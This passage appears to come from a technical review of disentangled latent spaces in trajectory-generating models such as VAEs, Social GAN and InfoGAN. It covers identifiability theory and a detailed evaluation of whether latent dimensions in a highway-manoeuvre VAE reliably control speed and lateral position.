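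They also found no way to recognise, without labels, the runs that happened to score well. Reconstruction error, the size of the divergence penalty and similar quantities showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. They then chose settings by their score in one run, used them in a new run, and compared the result with a randomly selected model. The new run did at least as well 80.7 per cent of the time when the images and the measure stayed the same, but only 59.3 per cent when the images changed and 54.9 per cent when both changed.

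These were image models from 2018 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to trajectory models. Trajectory researchers can also pick out the seeds that produced good axes, because speed and turning are easy to measure.

### A preference that nobody designed

Rotating the latent space doesn't change the ideal VAE objective, but it can change the objective as usually implemented. The usual encoder adds independent noise to each latent dimension, so its distribution over codes (the approximate posterior) has a diagonal covariance matrix. Rolínek and colleagues showed that this simplification favours certain axes.

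The walkers can illustrate why. For a walker at average speed, a unit of $z_1$ moves the endpoint after 4.8 seconds by 1.44 metres and a unit of $z_2$ moves it by 2.01 metres. If the encoder adds noise with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the expected squared error at the endpoint is about

$$1.44^2\,\sigma_1^2 + 2.01^2\,\sigma_2^2 \;\geq\; 2 \times 1.44 \times 2.01\;\sigma_1\sigma_2 = 5.79\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

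The model reaches this minimum by putting less noise on the dimension with the larger effect. For informative dimensions, a given divergence penalty roughly fixes the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$, so the minimum is lowest for the axes with the smallest factor in front of that product. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes each one move the endpoint by 1.75 metres and raises the minimum to $6.11\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$. The minimum is therefore about 5 per cent lower with separate axes for speed and turning.

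This preference is weak, and it disappears where both dimensions have equal effects, as they do for a walker at 0.86 metres per second. It is stronger when the effects differ more. In an example from Rolínek and colleagues, rotating the axes by 45 degrees more than doubled the minimum error.

This mechanism generally favours axes whose effects on the output are perpendicular, much like principal components, and these axes need not match the factors that people name. In the version of the walkers where the turn depends on both latent dimensions, the directions with perpendicular effects are the two singular vectors of the Jacobian, and both mix speed with turning.

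Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by giving a β-VAE, a VAE with extra weight on the divergence penalty, an encoder whose noise could be correlated across dimensions. On pictures of simple shapes, this lowered its disentanglement score from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) ran a similar test with an even more flexible noise distribution. On another set of images, DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 and the mutual information gap from 0.23 to 0.06, averaged over ten seeds. The ordinary models' DCI scores varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.30, but both teams found a drop on every dataset they scored, which is good evidence that the diagonal noise matters. A GAN has no encoder to add this noise, so the mechanism can't explain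 any directions in Social GAN.

### Assumptions that make the axes identifiable

A model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine a single set of latent coordinates, usually except for their order and the scale of each. Since the theorem rules out identifiability for unrestricted models, every result that establishes it relies on some restriction.

Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, restricted the generator. They assumed local isometry, which means that a small latent step of a given length always changes the output by the same amount. In terms of the Jacobian,

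$$J(z)^\top J(z) = I.$$

Two classical algorithms used in sequence provably recover the factors if the factors are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian and the data is unlimited. The first flattens the curved set of outputs, which leaves only a linear mixture of the factors, and the second separates them with independent component analysis. The procedure succeeded on all eight sets of realistic images used to test it, each with two known factors, while ordinary autoencoders did no better than PCA. For images of cats that varied in pose and fur colour, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders.

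Speed and turning don't satisfy this assumption. A turn of ten degrees moves a fast walker's endpoint further than a slow walker's. The theorem still holds if each factor is rescaled separately, but rescaling the turn alone can't remove a difference that depends on speed.

Simon and colleagues' condition is less strict, requiring only that the effects of different factors be perpendicular at every point, whatever their size, and that they meet a technical condition on how they vary together. The imaginary walkers qualify because going faster moves each point of the path forwards along the walker's course, while turning moves it sideways. But perpendicular effects alone are not enough to identify the factors. In Simon and colleagues' example, a ball's position on a field can be recorded as $x$ and $y$ or as a distance and an angle, and both descriptions have perpendicular effects.

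They choose between such descriptions by also requiring that every combination of factor values can occur. Suppose walkers go at 0.6 to 1.8 metres per second and turn by up to 40 degrees either way, in any combination. We could also describe them by their forward and sideways velocities, which reach 1.8 and 1.16 metres per second. But no walker can reach both maximums at once, because that would take a speed of 2.1 metres per second. Speed and turning therefore meet the requirement, while the two velocities don't. Speed and turning wouldn't meet it for cars, which can't take a sharp bend at motorway speed.

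Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on simulated data with three to nine factors. The unrestricted models fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Models with a penalty for non-perpendicular effects did far better and often recovered the factors almost perfectly. The simulated data were designed to satisfy the assumptions. Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it doesn't contradict Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which concerns models without such restrictions.

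Another approach, from Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, lets the distribution of $z$ depend on side information, such as a class label or a time segment, while keeping the latent dimensions independent within each class. Suppose speed varies more among walkers in a station than in a park. The station's latent cloud is then an ellipse stretched along the speed axis, and rotating it by 45 degrees would correlate the two dimensions, violating the independence assumption. The theorem requires enough different classes, which means at least three for two Gaussian dimensions in which only the variance changes. If only the averages differ between classes, the clouds stay round and the rotation remains undetermined. On simulated data with five sources and 40 segments, the model's latent dimensions had an average correlation above 0.95 with the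 true sources, while three VAEs without the side information failed to recover them.

Khemakhem and colleagues' result does not cover a conditional VAE with a prior network, even though the model's latent distribution depends on the observed past. They assumed that the generator does not change with the side information, but a CVAE's decoder also receives the past, so it can undo a different rotation for each past. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) addresses a closely related case, in which observed variables also enter the generator. The usual proof no longer works there, and restoring identifiability requires a strict assumption about the generator's form.

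Three papers from 2026 add possible restrictions. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* uses knowledge of which trajectories came from the same physical system. For traffic, the equivalent might be knowing which paths belong to the same driver. *Concept Modulation Models* analyses when observed attributes identify latent concepts, and when the result extends to attributes outside the training data. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* relies on "anchor features", outputs that each depend on only one latent dimension. A list of positions is unlikely to contain an anchor for speed, because turning also moves the later points. A separate output channel for speed could provide one.

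*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (November 2026) shows why such restrictions matter. If the latent distribution is unrestricted, exact identifiability fails for almost every parameter in the class of models the paper covers. Fixing any finite number of the distribution's moments, such as the mean and variance, doesn't help. However, the estimation errors can still shrink to zero as the data grow, so the estimates can be useful even without exact identifiability.

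The most direct remedy is to tell the model which dimension should carry speed, using labels or comparisons between trajectories during training.

### When speed depends on turning

Even a perfect training method could not always give speed and turning separate latent axes. If $z_1$ alone controls speed, $z_2$ alone controls turning, and the generator samples $z_1$ and $z_2$ independently, then speed and turning are independent in the generated paths. In real traffic, speed depends on turning because drivers slow down for sharp bends. A generator with independent latent dimensions can reproduce this dependence only if at least one dimension affects both factors.

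The walkers whose turn depends on both dimensions show what is still possible. Their speed and turn have a correlation of 0.6. Two generators can produce this population:

$$v = 1.2 + 0.3\,z_1, \quad h = 12\,z_1 + 16\,z_2$$

and

$$v = 1.2 + 0.18\,z_1 + 0.24\,z_2, \quad h = 20\,z_1.$$

In the first generator, the second axis controls only turning, while the first axis changes both speed and turning. In the second generator, the second axis controls only speed, at 0.24 metres per second per unit. With these correlated data, a model with independent dimensions can have an axis that controls only speed or one that controls only turning, but not both, and the data don't determine which one it gets.

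The same construction works for curved relationships. A model of traffic could use one dimension for the sharpness of the bend and another for how fast a driver goes compared with others in similar bends. It could equally use one for speed and another for how sharply a driver turns compared with others at the same speed. In either model, the two dimensions can be independent and reproduce the data. An engineer using the first model can speed up a car on the same bend by changing one dimension, but in the second, raising the speed dimension also straightens the road.

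### Heading is a circle

Compass heading raises a different problem because it jumps from 359 degrees to 0, which also made it awkward for the disentanglement scores. A single number that tracked heading without a jump would have to return to its starting value after a full circle, so different headings would share the same number.

The problem affects an encoder more than a generator. A generator can turn the heading clockwise by 90 degrees for each unit of $z$, starting from north at $z = 0$. The paths then change smoothly through a full turn as $z$ goes from $-2$ to $2$, and both of those values produce a walker going south. But an encoder can't determine from the path which of the two values produced it.

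Storing the cosine and sine of the heading in two dimensions removes the jump, but a fixed step then no longer has a fixed effect. Let the first coordinate point east and the second north, and add 0.5 to the second. A walker going east, at $(1, 0)$, moves to $(1, 0.5)$ and turns left by 27 degrees. A walker going west turns right by 27 degrees, and one going north doesn't turn at all. To turn everyone left by the same angle $\theta$, the program has to rotate the pair:

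$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) offers a definition that allows for this. It requires each kind of transformation of the world, such as rotating an object or changing its size, to affect only its own part of the latent space. As *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) explains, the definition doesn't fix how many dimensions each part has or which axes describe it. In the linear version from *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020), each transformation must also act on its part as a matrix, as the rotation above does. By this standard, a code that keeps heading in its own plane is disentangled, even though no axis or direction corresponds to heading.

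Even a separate plane may be impossible for some inputs. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, proved that a continuous encoder can't give a finite group of transformations, such as rotations in fixed steps, its own part of the latent space for every possible input. The problem is inputs that a transformation leaves unchanged, such as a picture of an equilateral triangle rotated by 120 degrees. The same happens with the path of a pedestrian who stands still. Rotating that path changes nothing, so it has no heading. Two pedestrians who drift one centimetre, one north and one south, have almost identical paths, yet a pure heading code would have to put them on opposite sides of the circle. Since pedestrians often stop, this discontinuity would arise regularly in a model of street scenes.

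In experiments by Bouchacourt and colleagues, VAEs trained on rotated pictures of the digit 4 mostly learned a single dimension that turned the digit. When the training pictures included all ten digits, the same kinds of model spread the rotation over many dimensions, and PCA didn't reveal a small subspace that contained it. A model trained with the known rotation angles and constrained to rotate only the first two latent dimensions worked for some digits but failed for others. They propose letting a transformation act on the whole latent vector instead. This is a natural description for paths, because rotating twelve positions changes all 24 coordinates.

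A latent axis could still match modest turns, since the range from 40 degrees left to 40 degrees right doesn't close into a circle. Even for larger turns, a path that curves left through 180 degrees differs from one that curves right through 180 degrees, although both end with the same heading. Gupta and colleagues varied Social GAN's noise while holding the observed past fixed, so their left–right direction concerned turns relative to a known course, and the fact that headings form a circle doesn't count against it.

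### Left or right, with nothing in between

Suppose a pedestrian approaches a pillar and can pass it on either side. A GAN draws its noise $z$ from a connected space, in which a straight line joins any two values. A neural network is normally a continuous function, so small changes in $z$ produce small changes in the path. If one value of $z$ produces a path to the left of the pillar and another produces a path to the right, some value on the line between them must produce a path into the pillar.

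Training can make such paths rare but can't eliminate them. For example, let the sidestep be $\tanh(kz)$ metres, which approaches 1 metre to one side for large $z$ and 1 metre to the other for very negative $z$. With $k = 1$, about 42 per cent of random draws give a sidestep of less than half a metre. With $k = 10$, only 4 per cent do. But the steeper generator is harder to steer, because changing $z$ has almost no effect over most of its range and then abruptly switches the path to the other side near $z = 0$. A plot of the sidestep against $z$ would still show a monotone curve, even though a user couldn't use $z$ to move the path gradually from one side to the other.

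In *MG-GAN*, Dendorfer, Elflein and Leal-Taixé (2021) measured the problem and proposed a remedy. Their model has several generators, which learn to specialise in different routes, and a separate network that estimates from the scene how likely each generator is to be relevant. A classifier trained to identify which generator made a path helps keep the generators different. To predict a path, the model selects a generator and then draws random noise for it.

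The dataset simulated about 80,000 pedestrians at junctions with two or three ways out, so that all the possible routes were known. Precision was the share of generated paths that stayed close to a possible route at every step, and recall was the share of possible routes that the generated paths covered. The table gives the effect of each part of the model.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
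| One generator | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Several generators | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Several generators and the classifier | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Several generators and the selecting network | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| All three parts | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Adding generators alone covered more routes but produced even more unrealistic paths. The gain in precision came from making the generators specialise or selecting the relevant ones. Dendorfer and colleagues also tried an InfoGAN with a discrete latent variable, which could in theory assign one value to each exit. It didn't learn to do so and produced many paths between the exits. A model with separate latent values therefore won't necessarily use them for separate choices.

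Moving step by step through a single generator's latent space also produced unrealistic paths between the routes, while each of MG-GAN's generators kept to one route. In a multi-generator model like this, the choice of generator determines whether a path goes left or right, and a latent direction only describes variation within one route.

The advantage was smaller on a simulated dataset in which people had marked several plausible futures for the same past. Precision was 0.71 for MG-GAN and 0.55 for a single generator trained with the variety loss, and recall was nearly the same. Ordinary recordings may contain few such cases. Dendorfer and colleagues grouped similar pasts and estimated that scenes in the datasets used for Social GAN had an average of 1.34 separate routes, and those in a set of Stanford University drone videos had 1.15. On the drone videos, the average error was 14.6 pixels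 for the single generator and 13.6 for MG-GAN. So for most pedestrians in these recordings, the possible futures form one continuous range, and moving along a latent direction can cover it without crossing a gap.

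## What do careful measurements find in a driving model?

Researchers often label a latent dimension after looking at a few generated paths. For example, Li, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with a Transformer-enhanced Conditional Variational Autoencoder*, trained a CVAE with 20 latent dimensions on pairs of vehicles driving through a roundabout. They varied one dimension at a time from −3 to 3 in five steps, with the others at zero, and plotted the results. Raising one dimension made a vehicle brake before the roundabout and accelerate after entering it, and raising another delayed the other vehicle's entry. The plots don't show how much of the variation in speed a dimension accounts for, whether it has the same effect from other starting points, or whether a much simpler method would have found that effect too.

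Mammen and colleagues addressed these questions with a protocol of five layers, each a separate test. They applied the full protocol to their highway VAE and parts of it to a GAN and two other models.

### The manoeuvres and the measurements

The training data consist of about 44,600 manoeuvres from 1,735 hours of recordings on German highways. In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the recording vehicle's lane. In a cut-out, it leaves that lane, and in a cut-through, it crosses the lane in one continuous movement. Each can go left or right, which makes six types. Cut-throughs are rarer than cut-ins and cut-outs, according to *Generation of Multiple Types of Driving Scenarios with Variational Autoencoders* (2025), which describes an earlier VAE for the same six types.

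Mammen and colleagues numbered the VAE's ten latent dimensions from 0 to 9. They gave each manoeuvre type its own average value along dimension 0 and left the other nine dimensions free. Their training objective includes a penalty that pulls each code towards the value for its type, although they list the penalty's weight as "not used" in their settings. Either way, the types form separate clusters along dimension 0 because of the labels.

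They measured twelve quantities for each manoeuvre. Six describe the whole manoeuvre: the starting and final speed, the change in speed, the starting and final lateral position, and the average lateral speed during the lane change. The other six are the acceleration and duration of each of three phases, before, during and after the lane change. The middle phase runs from 5 to 95 per cent of the vehicle's sideways shift.

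### What a probe can predict from the code

The first test trains probes to predict each quantity from the code, and the second compares the VAE's dimensions with principal components of the raw data. The table gives the $R^2$ for both.

| Quantity | Linear probe, ten dimensions | Neural network, ten dimensions | Best single dimension | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting speed | 0.941 | 0.977 | 0.760 | 0.711 |
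| Final speed | 0.951 | 0.977 | 0.743 | 0.721 |
| Change of speed | 0.756 | 0.888 | 0.501 | 0.767 |
| Starting lateral position | 0.952 | 0.989 | 0.762 | 0.676 |
| Final lateral position | 0.957 | 0.992 | 0.637 | 0.524 |
| Average lateral speed | 0.811 | 0.906 | 0.587 | 0.647 |
| Acceleration during lane change | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.327 | 0.520 |
| Acceleration before and after | 0.20–0.24 | 0.50–0.63 | under 0.16 | under 0.16 |
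| Duration of each phase | 0.07–0.11 | 0.46–0.66 | under 0.16 | under 0.16 |

A linear probe predicts the starting and final speeds and positions almost perfectly. The change in speed is harder to predict because it is usually small compared with the speeds themselves, so an error that is minor for either speed can be large relative to the change.

A neural network can also predict about half of the variance in the durations from the code, but a linear probe recovers almost none of it. Mammen and colleagues suggest that the VAE encodes continuous motion, and that the division into three phases is a human convention that its code need not match. They also found that the three-phase description, which assumes constant acceleration within each phase, fits the recorded speeds poorly, with an average $R^2$ of about 0.21, which supports this. The low scores for acceleration may therefore be due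 as much to a crude label as to a shortcoming of the model.

### Would a simpler method do as well?

Any compression that preserves a trajectory well must also preserve its speed, so a high probe score doesn't show that training taught the network anything about speed. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a demanding comparison because vehicles move smoothly enough for a few components to describe their paths accurately. In *Efficient Virtuoso*, Guillen-Perez (2025) found that 16 components captured 99.7 per cent of the variance in eight-second driving trajectories of 160 numbers each.

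The best VAE dimension has a higher $R^2$ than the best principal component by only 0.049 for starting speed and 0.022 for final speed. For the change of speed, the best principal component is higher by 0.266. The change of speed is the last speed value minus the first, so a component with negative weights early in the manoeuvre and positive weights later can capture it directly. The VAE does better on lateral position, by 0.086 and 0.113, but its best dimension for starting position is dimension 0, which had help from the labels.

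A different number of latent dimensions, or just a different training run, can reverse the comparison with PCA for speed. Mammen and colleagues also trained versions with 6 and 12 latent dimensions. With six, the best dimension for starting speed had an $R^2$ of 0.54 and the best for final speed 0.42, both well below PCA's scores, while the score for the change of speed rose to 0.69. The PCA figures are also somewhat uncertain, because a table in the appendix gives the best component for the change of speed an $R^2$ of 0.48 instead of 0.767. That table compares PCA with a GAN and may use generated trajectories, but Mammen and colleagues did not explain the difference.

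The October 2026 paper reports that dimension 5 carries speed, while *Guided Latent Spaces for Controllable Multi-Scenario Generation in Autonomous Driving*, the same team's earlier account of the guided VAE, reports that dimension 6 does. The two papers give identical reconstruction errors for all six manoeuvre types, so the dimensions may only have been renumbered. An engineer who reuses a published label should still check it on the model they are using.

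### Inside the decoder

Mammen and colleagues examined the activations of each decoder layer to see how the decoder turns the ten numbers into a manoeuvre, which neither probes nor PCA show. The six manoeuvre types formed separate clusters from the first layer onwards, as expected, since dimension 0 already separates them. Left cut-throughs lay between left cut-ins and left cut-outs at every layer, which makes physical sense because a cut-through is a cut-in followed by a cut-out.

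They also trained linear probes on each layer. For starting speed, the $R^2$ was 0.979 in the first layer, below 0 in a middle layer and 0.982 at the output. They concluded that the middle layers keep the information in a form that linear probes can't access. However, a linear probe for the whole trajectory scored at least 0.99 at every layer, and the starting speed is the first speed value in the trajectory. If a linear probe can recover all the speed values, it can recover that one. The negative scores could instead come from overfitting, since these layers have thousands of activations.

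### What happens when the code changes

Only the fourth test, which Mammen and colleagues call controllability, shows whether changing the code changes the manoeuvre as the probes suggest. A probe's result can be badly at odds with the model's behaviour. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, trained models to predict how objects move when a simulated robot finger pushes them. In one model, a linear probe could recover an object's drag almost perfectly, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

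In their traversals, Mammen and colleagues found a correlation above 0.7 between the distance moved and at least one quantity for these dimensions:

| Dimension | Highest correlation | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | Starting lateral position |
| 4 | 0.71 | Change of speed, acceleration during lane change |
| 5 | 0.87 | Starting and final speed |
| 9 | 0.80 | Final lateral position |

None of the other six dimensions exceeded 0.39. The paper reports five responsive dimensions in its text but lists four in its table. It analyses five dimension-quantity pairs further, which may explain the mistake.

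The paper describes these responses as monotone, but a correlation of this size can occur even if the response reverses over part of the range. A single jump in the middle of the range would also give a correlation of about 0.87, so even dimension 5 might only switch between slow and fast.

Next, they increased each free dimension by 0.2 and measured how much every quantity changed, in standard deviations. Dimension 5 changed both the starting and the final speed by 0.16, and its largest side effect was 0.03, on the final lateral position. If we treat the two speeds as one factor, the side effects on the other ten quantities add up to 0.14. The selectivity score, which is the intended change divided by the sum of the unintended ones, is about 1.1. Dimension 9 changed the final lateral position by 0.11, but its side effects add up to 0.21, including 0.04 on each of the two speeds, so its score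 is only about 0.5. These scores are rough because the published changes have only two decimal places and some of the quantities overlap.

The shape of the response is less clear. Mammen and colleagues describe fitting polynomials of degree one to three and accepting the simplest with an $R^2$ above 0.95. But they report degree-four fits for all five pairs, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.77, so none meets their criterion. They concluded that the response is strongly curved. Another explanation is that the fits combined manoeuvres that respond differently to the same change. This could explain the low $R^2$, because a degree-four polynomial can follow most smooth curves over a short range, but no single curve can fit several different responses at once.

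The separate fits for each manoeuvre type support this explanation, since they needed only polynomials of degree one to three. A line was enough to fit final position against dimension 9 in left cut-outs, but both kinds of cut-through needed a cubic. A line was also enough for final speed against dimension 5 in right cut-throughs, but left ones needed a cubic. An engineer would therefore have to calibrate the control separately for each type to get a particular speed. It would be a more serious problem if the effect reversed direction between types, but Mammen and colleagues did not report whether this ever happens.

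### Could a real vehicle drive it?

The fifth test compares recorded and generated manoeuvres with physical limits, because a dimension could control speed perfectly and still produce manoeuvres that no vehicle could perform. For example, combined acceleration must not exceed 0.8 times gravity, a typical limit for tyres on dry asphalt, and lateral jerk (the rate at which lateral acceleration changes) must stay below 5 metres per second cubed. The results cover five limits, although the method section lists only three.

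Some recorded manoeuvres also break the limits, so the generated ones should be compared with them. In four of the six types, generated manoeuvres passed about as often as recorded ones or slightly more often. For left cut-ins, 95.9 per cent of recorded manoeuvres passed every limit, compared with 90.8 per cent of generated ones. For left cut-throughs, the shares were 84.3 and 74.5 per cent. Most of the difference for left cut-throughs came from lateral jerk, where 98.3 per cent of recorded manoeuvres passed, compared with 76.6 per cent of generated ones.

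Mammen and colleagues attributed the problem to cut-throughs being rare and jerk being sensitive to small errors. Jerk is indeed sensitive. With positions 0.1 seconds apart, a one-centimetre error in a single position can change the calculated jerk by about 4 to 10 metres per second cubed, depending on the formula. Rarity is a weaker explanation, because right cut-throughs are also uncommon, yet generated ones passed slightly more often than recorded ones.

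This test used manoeuvres sampled from the whole model, so it does not show whether a manoeuvre remains drivable when someone changes dimension 5 enough to make the vehicle much faster.

### A speed direction in a GAN's noise

The appendix has a result that is more directly relevant to Social GAN. Mammen and colleagues trained a small GAN that turns ten random numbers into a highway manoeuvre. A linear probe on those numbers predicted the starting speed with an $R^2$ of 0.924, the final speed with 0.903 and the change of speed with 0.816. The first score implies that one latent direction has a correlation of about 0.96 with starting speed. Because the input is random noise, the scores are also evidence that changing it changes the speed.

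That direction combines more than one latent dimension. The best single dimension had an $R^2$ of 0.67 for starting speed and only 0.40 for final speed, so someone who tested only single dimensions would have found a much weaker control than the model contains.

For lateral position, by contrast, the linear probe's $R^2$ was only 0.268 for the starting position and 0.429 for the final one, while a neural network reached 0.999 for both. (The table's column headings appear to be out of order, but only this reading fits the reported differences between the probes.) The neural network's high score is unsurprising, because the noise completely determines the manoeuvre and a flexible enough probe should be able to predict any quantity from it. The low linear scores are more informative, because they suggest that no single direction controls lateral position over the whole latent space.

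This GAN shows that adversarial training can produce a strong speed direction without labels. But it generates complete manoeuvres with no observed past, so it can't show whether one direction works across different pasts, as a direction in Social GAN would have to. Mammen and colleagues also did not measure side effects in the GAN. Only 5 to 13 per cent of its manoeuvres stayed within all the physical limits, compared with 77 to 99 per cent of the recorded ones, so a clear speed direction doesn't show that a generator has learned how vehicles move.

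They also probed hidden activations in a small transformer and a recurrent network, but cautioned that both were only lightly trained demonstrations. In the transformer, linear probes reached 0.966 for starting speed and 0.935 for final speed, but PCA on the raw data reached 1.000 for both. In the recurrent network, probe scores depended on when the activations were read. The score for starting speed fell from 0.984 after ten time steps to 0.554 after 99, while the score for final speed rose from 0.793 to 1.000.

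### Accurate predictions with the wrong response

*What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?* (Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich, 2026) applies similar tests to a different kind of latent vector. An encoder turns half a second of recorded signals from a simulated vehicle into 64 numbers. A second network, the predictor, estimates what those numbers will be half a second or one second later. The study covers 90 models, one for each combination of five training conditions, six vehicles and three random seeds. In three of the conditions, the predictor also received the upcoming steering, accelerator and brake commands.

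They first tested whether the code retained the vehicle's position, yaw angle (the direction it points), forward and sideways speed, and turning rate. Linear probes had a median $R^2$ of 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the training condition, and neural-network probes had 0.97. But an untrained encoder with the same architecture and random weights scored 0.98 to 0.99 and beat the trained encoder in 89 of 90 comparisons. All six quantities were among the input signals, and even random weights preserve most of the information in a network's input.

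The code also places physically similar situations near each other, but the untrained encoder does so slightly better. For each moment of driving, Spotorno and colleagues found the 30 most similar moments in the physical quantities and the 30 most similar in the code. The two sets shared 27 per cent of their members, compared with 0.8 per cent by chance. The untrained encoder is a stricter control than the random vectors that Mammen and colleagues used, which only rule out that the probe produces high scores by itself.

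Spotorno and colleagues then asked whether a model that predicts accurately must also respond correctly to a changed command. It need not. Suppose a model's predicted speed differs from the true speed by

$$f_n(x) = \frac{\sin(n^2 x)}{n} \ \text{metres per second},$$

where $x$ is the position of the accelerator pedal. With $n = 100$, the prediction is never wrong by more than 0.01 metres per second. The slope of the error at $x = 0$ is $n$, however, so the model's estimate of how speed changes with the pedal is wrong by 100 metres per second per unit. As $n$ grows, the prediction error shrinks towards zero and the error in the response grows without limit.

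If a driver always brakes before the same bend, a model can predict the lower speed from the vehicle's position and learn little about the brake's effect. To test how models respond to commands, Spotorno and colleagues changed one command slightly for half a second in the simulator and made the same change in the model's input. In the three conditions where the predictor received commands, its median response to a future command was between a third and a half of the correct size, and responses were often in the wrong direction. The median error was about as large as if the model had not responded at all. When they changed past commands instead, the models responded five to nine times too strongly.

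Only 30 of these 90 models forecast one second ahead more accurately than assuming that nothing would change, so a more accurate network is a better test of the argument. Spotorno and colleagues trained one to predict the six quantities directly, and it had an $R^2$ of 0.985 after one second. Its response had roughly the right direction but was about 30 per cent too large, and its total error was about as large as if it had not responded at all. Accurate forecasts therefore did not ensure accurate responses.

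The errors also affected decisions. Spotorno and colleagues used the latent models to choose among five to seven similar commands and scored each choice from 0 for the best available to 1 for the worst. The models averaged about 0.55, while keeping the original command scored 0.19. The evidence comes from one simulated route with one automated driver, and the main response test used one situation per vehicle, so the errors may be larger or smaller in other models.

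The mathematical argument does apply to latent directions. A decoder that accurately reconstructs recorded manoeuvres from their codes can still respond wrongly when someone changes a code. Training a VAE gives some protection against this, because it adds noise to each code and so penalises fluctuations in the decoder's output over distances smaller than the noise, but it doesn't guarantee the right response to larger changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated a related failure in a simulated balancing task. They gave a planner a perfect code for the current state and added errors only to its predictions of the next state. The planner's performance fell, although probes on the code still scored 1.

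### How far each factor gets

The table below uses the six claims about a latent direction to compare these results. It includes all the evidence from Mammen and colleagues' VAE and the evidence on speed from their GAN.

| Factor | Supported | Doubtful or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (dimension 5) | Linear prediction; changes with the dimension; mostly in one dimension | Monotone response; the same response in every manoeuvre type; only moderately selective |
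| Change of speed (dimension 4) | Partial linear prediction; changes with the dimension | Not separate from acceleration; only about half the variance in one dimension |
| Starting lateral position (dimension 0) | Linear prediction; changes with the dimension; mostly in one dimension, with help from labels | Monotone response; side effects; manoeuvre types |
| Final lateral position (dimension 9) | Linear prediction; changes with the dimension | Not selective; response differs between manoeuvre types |
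| Phase durations | Prediction by a neural network only | No free dimension changes them noticeably |
| Speed in the GAN | Linear prediction; changes along a mixed direction | Monotone response; side effects; behaviour with an observed past |

The evidence is strongest for speed in the VAE. It supports the second claim, that moving along the direction changes the factor, but does not show that the direction is a dependable control. Speed also satisfies much of the last claim, since a single dimension holds most of the linear information about it. A factor can have its own axis and still respond unevenly along it.

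Mammen and colleagues did not measure heading, so it is missing from the table. The closest of their twelve quantities is average lateral speed, which is positive for a lane change to the left and negative for one to the right. Dimension 0 predicts it best, but labels for left and right manoeuvres helped set that dimension's values. Their VAE therefore provides some evidence that a speed dimension can emerge without labels, but no evidence that a turning dimension can.

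## Can a latent dimension be trained to carry a chosen factor?

Mammen and colleagues had to search their trained VAE for the dimension that carried speed, and retraining the model could move speed to another dimension or spread it over several. An engineer who needs a speed control can instead train the model so that a chosen dimension carries speed. Methods for doing this differ in how much information they supply, from training that only ensures a dimension affects the path to models in which researchers write the equations of motion themselves.

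### Making a dimension matter

A GAN's generator may ignore part of its input. To prevent this, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the random input into ordinary noise $z$ and a few separate numbers $c$. They call $c$ a latent code, but it is a random draw, like the noise, and no encoder computes it. They then added a reward for the mutual information between $c$ and the output:

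$$\min_{G} \max_{D} \; V(D, G) - \lambda\, I(c;\, G(z, c)),$$

where $V$ is the usual GAN objective and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so a third network, $Q$, receives the generated sample and estimates which $c$ produced it. The quality of its estimates gives a lower bound:

$$I(c;\, G(z,c)) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid G(z,c))\big] + H(c).$$

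The entropy $H(c)$ is fixed, so training adjusts $Q$ and the generator together to make $c$ easy to recover from the output. For handwritten digits, one such input had ten equally likely values. The bound quickly reached its maximum of 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, while an ordinary GAN with the same extra input made little use of it. Each value mostly produced images of one digit, and two continuous inputs controlled the digits' slant and width. The researchers found out what each input controlled by looking at the pictures after training.

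The reward alone cannot determine what each number in $c$ represents, because mutual information stays the same when an invertible function mixes the numbers. An entangled generator of the kind in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem would therefore receive the same reward as one with separate axes for speed and turning.

*Social Ways* (Amirian, Hayet and Pettré, 2019) applied InfoGAN to pedestrians, with two continuous numbers in $c$ and 62 noise values. The aim was to stop the generator from leaving out possible routes. In a test with artificial walkers who started from six points on a circle and could each take three routes, InfoGAN kept almost all the routes, while a plain GAN and Social GAN's variety loss did not. However, the paper doesn't report what the two numbers control. Its $Q$ also receives the observed past, so it could recover a number that raises speed after one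 past and lowers it after another.

Dendorfer and colleagues' discrete InfoGAN failed to separate the exits of simulated junctions. They point out that the probabilities of its discrete latent values are fixed in advance, so they cannot adapt to the number of exits in a scene.

### Same manoeuvre or different?

*DiversityGAN* (Huang, McGill and colleagues, 2019) adds information about which trajectories are alike. Its vehicle predictor combines the observed past with ten noise values to compute two vectors, a high-level one with two numbers and a low-level one with 72. Both vectors depend on the past, so they are activations inside the generator, not noise. Hand-written rules label each trajectory as showing or not showing each of six behaviours (accelerating, decelerating, turning left, turning right, following a lane and changing lanes), or leave the label undefined. For each behaviour,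 training pulls the high-level vectors of two trajectories together if their labels match and pushes them apart if their labels differ.

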